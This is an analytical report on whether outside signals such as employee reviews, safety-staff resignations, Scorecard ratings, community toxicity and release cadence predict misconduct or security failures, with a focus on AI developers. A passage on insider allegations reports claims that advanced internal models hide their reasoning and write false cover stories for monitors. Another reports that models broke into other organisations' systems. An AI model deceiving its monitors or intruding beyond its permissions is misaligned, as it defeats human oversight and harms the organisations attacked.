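Star ratings leave out most of what a reviewer knows, so Campbell and Shang (2022), in *Tone at the Bottom*, used the text of reviews. They looked for words that appeared more often in reviews of companies that went on to commit violations than in reviews of otherwise similar companies that did not. They combined the word counts into indices of misconduct risk, with separate indices for the pros, cons and advice-to-management sections. According to *Glassdoor reviews as a signal of corporate misconduct*, a summary of the research, the data covered more than 4,000 public companies from 2008 to 2016, and the vocabulary contained more than 11,500 words.

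Some of the most heavily weighted words were predictable, such as "harass" and "integrity". Others, such as "Saturday" and "hour", matter only because people complain about their schedules at companies that push their staff hard. Wells Fargo, the American bank whose employees opened two million fake accounts, shows why analysing the words in reviews can work better than using star ratings. Several reviewers mentioned the high sales goals that caused the scandal but didn't see them as a problem, and gave the bank's culture four or five stars out of five. The bank's index rose by at least two standard deviations (a measure of how widely a figure normally varies) between 2008 and 2013, when a newspaper exposed the practice, and then fell sharply.

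The researchers tested the indices on data they had not used to build them. The indices improved predictions of violations even when the model also included company size, financial performance, industry, past violations, press coverage and star ratings. When the model included two years of history, the indices were its second most influential group of variables, behind past violations and ahead of size and press coverage. That model as a whole had a pseudo-R² of 35%, on a scale where 0 means no better than guessing from the base rate and 100% means perfect prediction. Much of the 35% comes from knowing which companies had broken the law before.

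Campbell and Shang found the text most useful for longer-term risk and for companies with little history of misconduct, which is encouraging because most AI developers have a short record. However, the method has to draw its vocabulary from thousands of companies, and words that indicated pressure in a bank branch may not do so in a research laboratory. The 67 types of violation also ranged from breaches of aviation and nuclear safety rules to unpaid wages, price-fixing and bribery, so good overall performance doesn't show that the indices predict safety violations in particular.

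### When the reviews were written

A low rating may result from a scandal, just as a poor survey score may result from an accident. Zhou and Makridis (2019), in *Financial Misconduct and Changes in Employee Satisfaction*, found that ratings fell by 0.32 standard deviations in the years after a company's financial misconduct became public. The drop was 0.21 in the year of the announcement and grew later, which the researchers attribute mainly to lasting damage to the company's reputation.

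Ratings also fell by 0.20 standard deviations during the misconduct. The decline was concentrated among older employees and those in the same state as the headquarters, who were more likely to know about it. Employees elsewhere slightly raised their ratings. The estimated drop in the headquarters state was 1.89 standard deviations, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 0.20 and probably rests on few reviews. Other research on fraud found sharper declines among reviewers who were not managers or had already left, so it isn't clear whose reviews an outsider should read most closely.

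Adding employee ratings to a model based on financial data raised the share of misconduct cases it placed in the riskiest quarter of the sample from 61.5% to 84.6%. About a quarter of the honest companies would also fall in that group, so the likelihood ratio rises from about 2.5 to 3.4. But those percentages match 8 and 11 cases out of 13, and Zhou and Makridis appear to have scored the model on the same data they used to fit it, so the eight additional variables could have picked out three more cases by luck.

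### Reviews and data breaches

The closest evidence on security is a comparison of 71 public companies, 41 of which had suffered a data breach by a current or former employee. Such breaches were related to overall ratings, ratings for pay and benefits, and expressions of joy, fear and anxiety in the reviews. The sample is small, and because the researchers chose it so that more than half of the companies had been breached, it can't show how much a bad rating should worry a customer of an ordinary company. The comparison also leaves out attacks by people who never worked at the company. A poor rating for pay may reflect employees with a motive to steal data, but it doesn't show whether the company patches its servers against outside attacks.

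The research on employee reviews mostly concerns fraud and other legal violations, not security, and it doesn't cover the behaviour of AI systems. *The Wisdom of Electronic Employee Crowds* (2025), a review of 70 articles in finance, accounting, economics and management, found that researchers had mainly used the reviews for questions such as how well a company will perform.

### Departures and warnings at AI developers

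The best-known insider statements about AI developers come from people who sign their names. Several employees left OpenAI in 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, left in April. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike left in May. The two had led the "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI systems far more capable than people. Fortune (2025) quotes Leike's complaint that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team, and journalists reported that it had never received the computing power the company had promised.

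*Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports that by August the co-founder John Schulman and at least seven other researchers had also left. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and believed in its scientific approach to risk. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI), left in October.

Anthropic faced little such criticism until February 2026, when Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research, resigned with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". He wrote that he had seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, but Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) notes that he gave no specific reason for leaving.

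In September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake, whereas Anthropic's staff understood the danger but believed they had to beat a less responsible rival. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon called the safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, rather than fake.

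Two senior employees who stayed at Anthropic partly agreed with him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, which means getting an AI that is far more capable than people to act as its developers intend. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team there, wrote that the more senior employees were more worried.

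David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an Atlantic essay, he argued that OpenAI works by trial and error, fixing problems as they appear. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns* (2026) quotes him as saying that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures are growing as the systems become more capable. OpenAI answered that it continues to improve its safety measures.

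The broadest of these warnings came from anonymous sources. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies, who said that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

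### Counting safety staff

The most quoted count of safety staff is Kokotajlo's estimate that OpenAI had about 30 people working on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained by August 2024. If he was right, this was more than ordinary turnover, since a team of 30 that loses 15% of its people a year would lose four or five, not 14.

But the figure is one former employee's estimate, and it depends on who counts as a safety researcher. Goldman notes that some members of the dissolved team moved to other teams, where they could do similar work, and that other employees worked on the safety of OpenAI's existing models. A company could also reduce its safety headcount by spreading the same people across its product teams, and outsiders couldn't tell from the number alone whether this made their work more effective or left them with no power to delay a launch.

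In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) suggested that all the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, an estimate she calls rough. Even an exact count would not distinguish a researcher who can stop a launch from one whose memos nobody reads, and the nuclear and injury surveys suggest that this difference matters more than whether a safety department exists.

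### Who can leave, and who can speak

The number of safety-minded employees who resign from an AI developer partly reflects how much it once invested in safety, so outsiders should at least compare departures with the size of the group that people are leaving. If one developer employs 100 safety researchers and loses 10% of them in a year, while another employs five and loses 20%, the first will have ten departures and the second only one, although the second has twice the rate. A developer that never hired any safety-minded people will have no such departures.

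Safety researchers may also resign because of a forecast rather than any carelessness at the company. Kokotajlo suspected that many of his colleagues shared his belief that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it. Prominent researchers such as Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun thought at the time that AGI was decades away and that fears of extinction were overblown. Two honest people could look at the same testing procedures and disagree about whether to resign because they had different expectations of what the company was about to build.

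Silence is equally hard to interpret. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements forbade departing employees to criticise the company, and those who refused to sign could lose equity they had already earned. After the terms became public, OpenAI said that it would not enforce them and released former employees from them. Comparisons of public complaints before that date are therefore suspect, since a company with such terms would draw fewer complaints than an equally troubled one without them. Criticism is more credible when the critic expects to lose something by making it, because the sacrifice makes sense mainly for a person who believes the warning. This is close to Spence's condition for an informative signal.

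Equity can keep employees quiet even without such a clause. Ji and colleagues cite earlier research arguing that companies that misreport their accounts grant stock options to ordinary employees to deter whistleblowing. AI developers have an innocent reason to pay in shares, since they compete for scarce researchers, but the shares may still make employees less willing to speak out before a public offering.

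Few employees speak out. In a company of 5,000 people, a journalist could find 50 alarmed sources even if 99% of the staff were content. Two dozen sources can therefore show that there is a debate, and they may be right about the models, but they can't show what "many" employees think. More than 1,300 employees across the leading developers signed a July 2026 letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. They are much harder to dismiss as a handful of malcontents, but their number doesn't show what share of staff agree. Some who declined to sign may have feared for their careers, and others may have thought the letter was wrong.

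The letter is also little help in choosing between suppliers, because it came from several companies and concerned the whole industry. Hubinger's 10% estimate is little help for the same reason, since it is about AI in general, not Anthropic's models.

The autumn warnings are weaker as predictions because Coxon and Robinson resigned after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations' systems that summer. Robinson's essay also cites the Hugging Face break-in, so the two are not independent evidence. The 2024 departures preceded a serious failure at OpenAI, but Anthropic, with far fewer public critics among its former staff, had similar failures in the same summer. Two companies are too few to estimate a likelihood ratio, and this comparison gives no sign that departures predict which developer will have such failures.

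### Specific allegations

An allegation is more useful when someone could show it to be false, which depends on what it claims and not on how alarmed the speaker sounds.

| Warning | What could confirm or refute it |
|---|---|
| Leike: safety lost out to products at OpenAI | Records of how much computing power his team received |
| Sharma: the world is in peril | Nothing about Anthropic in particular |
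| Hubinger: Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence | A published plan that outside researchers find credible |
| Robinson: trial and error brings failures of growing scale | The number and severity of OpenAI's later incidents |
| Unnamed staff: the strongest models hide their reasoning | Test results and monitoring records, if a regulator demands them |

The claim about hidden reasoning is the most useful to an investigator. Mills's sources told her that the most advanced internal models sometimes conceal their reasoning or write a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. The AI Office could ask both companies how often this happens and how they measure it. Robinson's claim is less precise, but he was in a good position to make it because he had seen what OpenAI knew before 12 launches. Hubinger's claim is credible because he is responsible for the work, he still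 has his job, and his admission does not obviously benefit his employer.

The companies' replies should be judged the same way. Nobody can check OpenAI's statement that it is proud of its safety record. Anthropic's statement that it delayed training to improve security is more useful, because an auditor with access to its records could check when the delay happened and what changed.

The details that would let outsiders check an employee's warning are often confidential. In October 2026 OpenAI parted ways with three safety researchers who, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers, WSJ Reports* (2026), had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, but did not disclose what they had shared. It may have been right to act, since ignoring leaks is also a security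 risk. But its remaining employees now have good reason to keep any public warning vague, unless they can take the details to a regulator under legal protection.

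## Repository studies: visible security habits and community tone

In open-source projects, outsiders can see much of the detail that employees of AI developers can rarely publish. Anyone can open a project's repository, the online folder that holds its code and a history of every change, and see who approved a change, whether anybody answers bug reports and how politely people argue. Researchers have automatically collected this information from thousands of projects and compared it with the projects' known vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker can exploit. Publicly catalogued vulnerabilities get an identifying CVE number.

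### How Scorecard rates a project

The best-known tool for checking a repository's security habits is Scorecard, which the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), part of the nonprofit Linux Foundation, launched in November 2020. It scores a public repository from 0 to 10 on each of up to 18 habits. According to *OpenSSF Scorecard* (2022), each check has a weight based on how much risk a failure carries: 10 for critical risk, 7.5 for high, 5 for medium and 2.5 for low.

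| Check | What earns points | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Code review | A second person approves changes before they go in | 7.5 |
| Branch protection | Settings block changes to the main version of the code unless they meet set rules | 7.5 |
| Maintained | The project's maintainers, who have authority to change and publish it, have been active in the last 90 days | 7.5 |
| Vulnerabilities | The project has no unfixed known vulnerabilities | 7.5 |
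| Security policy | A file explains how to report a vulnerability | 5 |
| License | The project has a valid license | 2.5 |

The overall score is a weighted average:

overall score = sum of (weight × score) ÷ sum of weights

An inconclusive check returns −1 and counts toward neither sum. For example, a project that has never published a release on GitHub does not lose points for lacking signed releases.

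Most checks look for a trace that a habit leaves behind. In 2022 the security-policy check looked only for a file called SECURITY.md. Anyone can add one in a few minutes, and the check doesn't cover whether anybody reads the reports that arrive, so the decoupling that Meyer and Rowan described can easily happen here. The checks also miss some real habits, and a project that reviews its changes outside GitHub may get no credit for it. OpenSSF calls the checks heuristics with false positives and false negatives. Since version 5 the tool has also offered detailed findings, so a user who only needs to know whether a project is still active can look that up and ignore the overall score.

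Low scores are normal. *Operationalizing Research Software for Supply Chain Security* (2026) found a median of 2.9 for scientific research software and only 3.9 for projects of the Apache Software Foundation, a long-established open-source organisation. *Forecasting the Maintained Score from the OpenSSF Scorecard* (2026) cites an analysis of PyPI, the main public collection of Python software, in which 75.9% of packages scored zero for maintenance. Even if every package that later had a serious incident were among them, about 76% of the other packages would also have scored zero, because such incidents are rare. The likelihood ratio for a zero score therefore could not exceed 100 divided by 76, or about 1.3. Neglect may be dangerous, but it is too common for a zero score to show which packages will fail.

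### Two studies with opposite results

*Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (Zahan, Shohan and colleagues, 2022) tested whether packages with better scores had fewer vulnerabilities. The study started with about 958,000 packages from PyPI and npm, the equivalent collection for JavaScript, and kept the 2,422 with at least one vulnerability listed in public databases. These packages had about two reported vulnerabilities on average, and each extra point of overall score was associated with about 0.5 *more*.

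The overall score explained only 4% of the variation in the number of vulnerabilities. That corresponds to a correlation of 0.2, nearly as strong as the −0.24 between safety climate and later injuries, but packages with higher scores tended to have more vulnerabilities, not fewer. The researchers also built four models from the individual checks. The best explained 12% of the variation, and the worst did slightly worse than guessing the average for every package.

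They nevertheless concluded that maintenance, code review, branch protection and a security policy would help packages reduce their vulnerabilities. The results do not support this. Those habits ranked among the most important inputs to the models, but the ranking does not show whether an input goes with more vulnerabilities or fewer.

Zahan and Williams (2025), in *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption*, tried again with 146,951 npm repositories, about 60 times as many as before. They included projects without known vulnerabilities and adjusted for each project's age, size, downloads, contributors and direct dependencies (the packages it relies on directly). This time, projects with higher overall scores had fewer vulnerabilities. A second analysis, which matched high-scoring repositories with low-scoring ones that were similar in those respects, also linked higher scores to fewer vulnerabilities.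 But projects that did more code review still had more known vulnerabilities.

| | Zahan and colleagues (2022) | Zahan and Williams (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 2,422 npm and PyPI packages, all with known vulnerabilities | 146,951 npm repositories, with or without known vulnerabilities |
| Vulnerabilities counted | All those ever reported in the package | Those still unfixed in the project and its dependencies |
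| Adjustment for popularity | None | Downloads in the past year |
| Higher overall score | More vulnerabilities | Fewer vulnerabilities |
| More code review | Direction unclear | More vulnerabilities |

### Why the sign changed

Leaving out packages with no known vulnerabilities can by itself reverse a result. In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 high-scoring packages have three known vulnerabilities each, and 50 of 1,000 low-scoring packages have two each. The high-scoring group has fewer vulnerabilities in total, 60 against 100. But a researcher who studies only the packages with vulnerabilities will find an average of three in the high-scoring group and two in the other, and will report that good habits go with more vulnerabilities.

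The 2025 sample avoids this problem but has other gaps. Zahan and Williams excluded packages that no other package used and repositories that contained several packages. About 26,000 more repositories received no score, mainly because they were private or no longer existed. If some owners deleted their projects after a serious security problem, those failures would be missing from the sample.

Popularity probably explains much of the 2022 result. The sampled packages averaged 72 million downloads a year, and an average of 427 other packages depended directly on each. A popular package attracts people who look for flaws and contributors who can review one another's changes, so popularity can raise both its vulnerability count and its score. Zahan and colleagues suggested this explanation, but their models did not adjust for popularity.

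Reported vulnerabilities can also be a tiny part of the total. Zahan and colleagues cite a study of OpenMRS, a medical records system, in which researchers using five detection methods found 1,047 vulnerabilities when the public record listed 11. Even if many of the 1,047 were minor, a count that misses so many depends at least as much on how hard people have looked as on how safe the software is.

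The 2022 study also compared habits over the previous 90 days with vulnerabilities from a package's whole life. A project that had many vulnerabilities in 2018 and introduced code review in response would have both a good score and a long list of old vulnerabilities by 2022. Past security problems could therefore have raised the scores of the projects that had them, whereas accidents can lower the scores in a workplace survey.

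Zahan and Williams removed this mismatch by measuring habits and unfixed vulnerabilities at about the same time, which makes the comparison fairer. But neither study scored the projects first and then counted the vulnerabilities that appeared afterwards, so neither shows whether the scores predict later vulnerabilities, which an outsider choosing a supplier would need to know.

The two studies also counted different things. In the 2025 study, a project's total falls when its maintainers replace a flawed dependency with a repaired version, even if they have never found a flaw in their own code. Half of the repositories had at most one unfixed vulnerability, but the average was 16, so some had accumulated many. Because this total is largely a measure of upkeep, it makes sense that neglected projects would do badly on it, whereas the 2022 count penalised packages that many people had examined.

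### A score that contains the answer

The 2025 result has a more basic weakness, which is that the overall score used to explain vulnerability counts already includes a measure of vulnerabilities. OpenSSF's *Build better security habits* lists unfixed vulnerabilities among the 18 checks, and this check contributes to the overall score. A project gets 10 if it has no unfixed vulnerabilities, 9 if it has one, and so on down to 0 for ten or more. Zahan and Williams obtained many of their vulnerability counts by working backwards from this check.

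The overlap is large enough to matter. Under OpenSSF's weights, two abandoned repositories with identical habits would score 2.6 and 1.5 overall if the first had no known vulnerabilities and the second had ten. This assumes that both get full marks for having a license and for containing no compiled files, which reviewers would be unable to read. Six checks would return no result because neither repository has releases, proposed changes or automated workflows to inspect, and both repositories would fail all the other checks apart from the one for known vulnerabilities.

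Zahan's 2025 doctoral dissertation, *Evaluation of Security Practices Towards the Enhancement of Software Supply Chain Security*, which includes a later version of the npm analysis, gives a median overall score of 2.0. Comparing repositories above and below the median would therefore count one of these two abandoned projects as a high scorer and the other as a low scorer, although their owners behave identically.

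The overlap could not have had this effect in 2022. The researchers found no package in that sample with an open vulnerability, so every package would have received the same mark on that check. The change of sign between the two studies may therefore be partly due to how the score works rather than to better data.

To avoid this problem, Zahan's dissertation leaves out the vulnerabilities check when it examines habits one at a time. But it describes the overall score as Scorecard's weighted average, which would still include the check. Recalculating the score without the check would show how much of the association remains.

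The size of the 2025 effect needs correcting too. Zahan and Williams report a coefficient of −1.4, which they read as 1.4 fewer vulnerabilities for each extra point of score. Their model, however, has a log link, which means that it adds up effects on the logarithm of the expected count:

log(expected vulnerabilities) = constant − 1.4 × overall score + other terms

One more point therefore multiplies the expected number by *e* to the power −1.4, which is about 0.25. A project that would otherwise have 16 vulnerabilities should have about 4, not 14.6. (Strictly, this applies to the part of the model that counts vulnerabilities. Another part estimates the chance that a project belongs to a group that always has none.)

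A 75% reduction per point on a ten-point scale is implausibly large for an effect of better habits, and the overlap is an obvious reason to doubt it. The dissertation treats coefficients as percentage changes, which works well for small ones. A coefficient of −0.1, for example, means about 10% fewer. The dissertation also abandons the type of model that produced the −1.4 because the calculations did not converge on a reliable answer.

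For its matched comparison, the dissertation treats a score of 3 or more as high. It divides the projects into thirds by each of six characteristics, such as age or downloads, and reports the third with the strongest effect for each. High-scoring projects in those groups had 28% to 48% fewer unfixed vulnerabilities. These figures are more believable than 75%, but choosing the strongest third each time makes the typical effect look larger than it is. Matching also can't remove differences that nobody measured, such as the developers' skill or funding.

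### Code review and slow repairs

Zahan and Williams suggest that code review is associated with more known vulnerabilities because reviewers find them. This would be the same reporting effect that made Edmondson's open hospital units look dangerous. The explanation may well hold for flaws in a project's own code. But the 2025 count also includes flaws in dependencies, which other people normally find and report, and which reviewing changes to one project does little to uncover.

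Project size is another possible explanation. Projects with more contributors were much more likely to review their changes (a correlation of 0.61). They probably also rely on longer chains of other software, which an adjustment for direct dependencies would not fully capture. Either way, the result is no reason to distrust a project that reviews its code.

The researchers also measured how long projects kept using a dependency with a known vulnerability after a repaired version came out. This comes closer to measuring how a team behaves once it could know about a problem. Among the 15% of projects with data, the average was 1,085 days, or almost three years. In the main model, high-scoring projects updated slightly faster, but in the matched comparison they took about 75 days longer. In the dissertation's strongest groups, they were 245 to 430 days faster. Because the result changes with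 the method, the overall score is not a reliable guide to how quickly a team fixes known flaws. For an open project, an outsider can measure the delay directly from the public version history.

### Does a hostile community mean weaker security?

Public hostility is easier to notice than a missing branch-protection setting. It could plausibly weaken security too: abuse drives contributors away, those who remain have less time to review changes, and more flaws get through. Researchers have tested whether abuse drives contributors away, but not the whole path from abuse to security flaws.

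Sokiyna and Sharma (2026), in *Toxicity as a Threat Multiplier in Open Source Projects*, followed 18,301 GitHub repositories every quarter from 2015 to 2024. They compared each project with itself over time and removed trends common to all projects, so lasting differences between projects could not explain the results. On average, an increase in toxic comments did not predict fewer active contributors, but in projects that were already losing contributors, it predicted about 11 fewer in the next quarter.

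Losing 11 people would cripple a project with 15 contributors but barely affect one with 1,000. Toxicity and departures might also share a cause. For example, if the maintainers announce an unpopular change of direction, some contributors may insult them this month and quit the next.

Governance documents did not reduce the effect, and projects tended to adopt them in reaction to trouble. The evidence that foundation support helped was partial. An outsider should probably pay more attention to whether someone has the time and authority to deal with abuse than to whether the project has a written policy on it.

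*The Landscape of Toxicity* (Sarker, Turzo and Bosu, 2025) examined which projects have the most toxic comments. The researchers ran an automatic classifier over 101.5 million comments on proposed code changes in 2,828 projects, and it marked 0.74% as toxic. Two people then read 600 of the marked comments and agreed that 532 were toxic. But 58% of those contained profanity, and about one in eight was self-deprecating, as when programmers swear about their own bad code. A project's high toxicity rate may therefore reflect frequent swearing rather than hostility.

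Older and more popular projects were more toxic. A project with corporate sponsorship had about half the odds of being in the most toxic group rather than the least toxic one, while a game project had about seven times the odds. Toxicity had no significant connection to how often a project released new versions or to the number of issues people reported each month, which the researchers used as a rough measure of quality. Projects that resolved a larger share of their issues were less toxic.

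Neither study examined vulnerabilities or security incidents, and no published study appears to have tested whether toxic projects go on to have more of them. A simple comparison would probably find a link, because popular projects have more toxic comments and more people searching for flaws. The difficulty of the work could also confound the comparison, since Sarker and colleagues found more toxicity around complicated changes, which may also be more likely to contain mistakes. A useful study would need to adjust for popularity and difficulty, and measure tone before the vulnerabilities appeared.

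It is also uncertain whether having fewer contributors makes a project less secure. Zahan and colleagues cite research that found more vulnerabilities in projects with more developers. Those projects may have been larger or more closely watched, but the finding is a reason not to assume that a shrinking community will have more known flaws. Hostility can also come from outside the community. Neugebauer (2024), in *An Obvious Statement About Open Source*, argues that the accounts that harassed the maintainer of xz, a widely used compression tool, were probably part of the operation attacking the tool.

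Tone may be most informative when somebody reports a problem. *Silent Is Not Actually Silent* (2025), a study of bug-report discussions, found that toxicity arose when users thought maintainers were giving a serious bug too little priority. An angry discussion may therefore lead an outsider to a flaw that the maintainers have ignored. But users can be wrong about how serious a bug is, so the outsider still has to examine it.

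### What carries over to a closed AI developer

AI developers usually keep their most important code private, and many do the same with their best models. But they publish some software, such as libraries for connecting to a model and tools that let an agent work on a programmer's computer. A customer who installs this software has good reason to check whether its maintainers review changes and fix known flaws, because a vulnerability in it could expose the customer's systems.

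The same repositories are much weaker evidence about the rest of the company. The team that maintains a public library may have little to do with the teams that guard the models, and a developer that knows customers look at its public code can tidy it first. Zahan and colleagues describe a 2022 warning from the security company Checkmarx that attackers could falsify a repository's history to make it look older, or to make respected programmers appear to have worked on it.

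A bad score can mislead as well. Sarker and colleagues note that many popular projects, including the Linux kernel, use GitHub mainly to display copies of code developed elsewhere. If an AI developer works this way, its engineers may review every change on an internal system while Scorecard finds no reviews. One of the 18 checks also gives a project zero if all its contributors come from the same organisation, as one would expect of a company's own product.

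Scorecard was built to assess software repositories, and none of its checks covers who can copy a model's weights or whether an agent can escape from a test environment. A perfect score for OpenAI's public code would therefore have given Hugging Face little reassurance. At best, these scores could help predict some kinds of security incident, but there is no reason to expect them to predict safety failures.

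Raw vulnerability counts are no better for comparing developers, since they depend heavily on how many people have looked for them. A large customer could instead ask what share of changes to the private systems a second person reviews, and how long known flaws in those systems remain unfixed. An auditor could collect both figures automatically from every team, so that a company couldn't show only its best repositories. The npm studies don't prove that better figures would mean fewer breaches, but the figures would at least describe the systems the customer is worried about.

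Findings about community tone apply even less well to AI developers. Sarker and colleagues suggest that employees may behave better in public because of professional rules and the risk of losing their jobs, so polite comments from an AI developer's staff are weak evidence that they can raise safety concerns freely inside the company. Angry comments from users may mainly show that the product is popular. It would be more useful to check how soon the developer answered several old vulnerability reports, whether it fixed the flaws, and whether it treated the people who reported them as a help or a nuisance.

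## Release cadence: does shipping faster mean shipping less safely?

Outsiders can see how often a developer releases something new more easily than they can learn how it treats vulnerability reports. Critics of AI companies often take frequent releases as a sign of carelessness. The worry is reasonable, because each release adds something untried, and a team with a deadline next month may skip tests. But a team that releases often can also deliver repairs sooner. Researchers had an unusually good chance to compare these effects after 2011, when Mozilla sped up releases of its Firefox web browser and then also maintained a version with a slower release schedule.

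### Fast and slow Firefox

Before June 2011, a Firefox version could spend up to a year in early testing and another year in beta testing. Mozilla then began releasing a new version every six weeks. Organisations that couldn't keep up could install the Extended Support Release, which Mozilla maintained for about a year and changed almost only to fix serious security flaws. *Moving Targets* (Clark, Collis et al., 2014) compared the known vulnerabilities in the rapid releases and the Extended Support Release from January 2012 to the spring of 2013. Both came from the same code and the same organisation, which avoids many of the confounders in comparisons between companies.

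On average, each fast release added 290,000 lines of code and removed 160,000, so about 10% of the code changed every six weeks. A typical update to the slow line added 4,700 lines. Yet the fast line had only about 11% more known vulnerabilities than the slow one (465 versus 420), far fewer than if new code had brought new flaws in proportion. All but 45 of the 465 affected both lines, so users who gave up new features for a year avoided very few known flaws.

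Mozilla based the slow line on version 10 of the fast line, however, and later rebuilt it from version 17. A flaw that entered the code in version 6 and was still there in version 10 therefore counts as shared by both lines, even though it came from a fast release. The comparison shows what users gain by staying up to a year behind, but not whether Firefox would have been safer if Mozilla had never sped up.

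Disclosures before and after the switch bear more directly on that question. They averaged about 22 every six weeks in the two years before it and about 30 in the two years after. The counts varied so widely, from 0 to 76, that the rise could be chance. It could also be a reporting effect, since most of the flaws were in older code that people had had longer to search. Clark and colleagues conclude that the rate did not increase substantially, but the figures are too noisy to rule out a real rise of about a third.

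### Do attackers need time to learn new code?

Clark and colleagues explain their result by the time attackers need to learn unfamiliar code before they can find and exploit its flaws. This delay gives new software a "honeymoon" after release. Frequent releases renew the honeymoon, because Mozilla may have replaced the code by the time attackers have learned it. As support, they report that only about 3% of the vulnerabilities affecting an average version were in its new code and found while it was current. Of the 45 vulnerabilities that affected only the fast line, five began in the version that was current when they were found.

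Other figures in the paper fit this account less well. About 100 of the 617 vulnerabilities disclosed after the switch originated in code from the fast releases, and 41.5% of those were found while the version that introduced them was still current. The average fast version had been public for roughly a year when the study ended. At a steady rate of discovery, only about one in eight of these flaws would have been found in the first six weeks, so people seem to have found many of them quickly. The finders may have been people who already knew the code, such as Mozilla's own developers or researchers collecting its rewards for reporting flaws. Disclosures don't include flaws that attackers found and kept to themselves.

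Many other flaws probably surfaced after the Firefox study ended. *Original Sin of npm* (2026), a study of JavaScript packages, found a median delay of about 71 months between the release of the first vulnerable version and the publication of the flaw. Delays are probably shorter for Firefox, which gets much more scrutiny than most packages, but the Firefox study could follow even the first fast release for only about two years. The learning curve predicts a long delay, but the delay protects users only if the flawed code is gone before somebody finds the flaw.

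Testing offers a simpler explanation for the small number of flaws in new releases. Each version spent six weeks in development, six in stabilisation and six in beta testing. Mozilla had three future versions in preparation at once, which let it publish one every six weeks although each took 18 weeks:

preparation time = interval between releases × number of versions in preparation

*Understanding the impact of rapid releases on software quality* (Khomh, Adams and colleagues, 2014) reports that the audience for a new Mozilla version grew roughly tenfold at each stage, from about 100,000 people to 10 million by the beta. Mozilla also ran thousands of automated tests on each change. A flaw fixed during the 18 weeks before release would not count against any release. Attackers could study the code during those weeks too, because it was public throughout, so their unfamiliarity with it is a less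 convincing explanation.

The schedule may also have made developers more careful. Jesse Ruderman, who worked on Firefox's security, thought it helped overall. In *Rapid releases and security* (Ruderman, 2011), he argued that developers felt less pressure to push in a half-finished feature when the next release was only six weeks away, and that the security team could hold one back with less argument. But he also warned that attackers could exploit flaws before ordinary users received the fixes. Mozilla put security fixes into its public code so that volunteers could test them, which also let attackers read them and work out the flaws, and the fixes normally took 12 to 18 weeks to reach ordinary users.

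### Crashes and postponed repairs

Khomh and colleagues studied ordinary software quality, using crash reports and bug records from 2010 and 2011. They found no significant difference between fast and slow releases in bugs reported per day after release or in crashes per day. However, the crash data covered only the first five major fast versions, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. *Rapid releases and crashes* also reports similar crash rates for slow and fast versions, with 1.6 crashes per 100 daily users for the last slow major version and 1.4 and 1.6 for the first two fast ones.

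When the fast versions crashed, they crashed sooner, after a median of six minutes of use instead of 11. A Mozilla engineer told the researchers that most of this drop happened around the release of Firefox 4, which was still on the old schedule, and that other changes probably caused it. Mozilla also fixed bugs faster after the switch, but it fixed a smaller share of them, because developers left the harder ones for later versions.

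Frequent releases don't guarantee that finished fixes reach users promptly. It Will Never Work in Theory's *The Impact of Rapid Release Cycles on the Integration Delay of Fixed Issues* (2021) cites research on Firefox's rapid releases in which 98% of completed fixes and features missed at least one release before shipping. An outsider who sees a new version every six weeks therefore can't assume that it contains last month's fixes.

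### Busy packages and neglected ones

Firefox is a single product with a large, well-organised staff. *Faster Releases, Fewer Risks* (Shafin, Rabbi and colleagues, 2025) looks for a broader pattern in Maven, the main collection of Java software. It covers 10,000 randomly chosen packages, with about 203,000 releases between them, and compares each package's number of releases per year with the number of known vulnerabilities in its direct dependencies.

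Packages that were released more often had fewer known vulnerabilities in the software they relied on (a correlation of −0.50). That is about twice as strong as the link between a group's safety climate and its later injuries. Packages with fewer than two releases a year averaged about 20 of these vulnerabilities, while those with more than ten had fewer than five. Frequently released packages also used more up-to-date dependencies (a correlation of −0.42 between release speed and how outdated the dependencies were).

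Shafin and colleagues recommend faster releases because packages that release more often have fewer vulnerabilities in their dependencies, but neglect could produce the same correlation even if speed had no benefit. Suppose 100 active packages publish monthly and have two known vulnerabilities each in their dependencies, while 100 neglected ones publish about once a year and have 20 each. Across all 200, faster releases will correlate strongly with fewer vulnerabilities. But if the owner of a neglected package began to publish every month with the same old dependencies, all 20 vulnerabilities would remain. Releasing more often helps only if the owner uses the releases to replace the flawed dependencies.

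Package age also distorts the comparison. The researchers averaged over every release in a package's history, using a database that rates each dependency by what was known in August 2024. A package released in 2014 with the newest libraries of the day would therefore be counted as badly out of date and as having every flaw people have since found in those libraries. A package started in 2023 would look much better even if its developers were no more careful.

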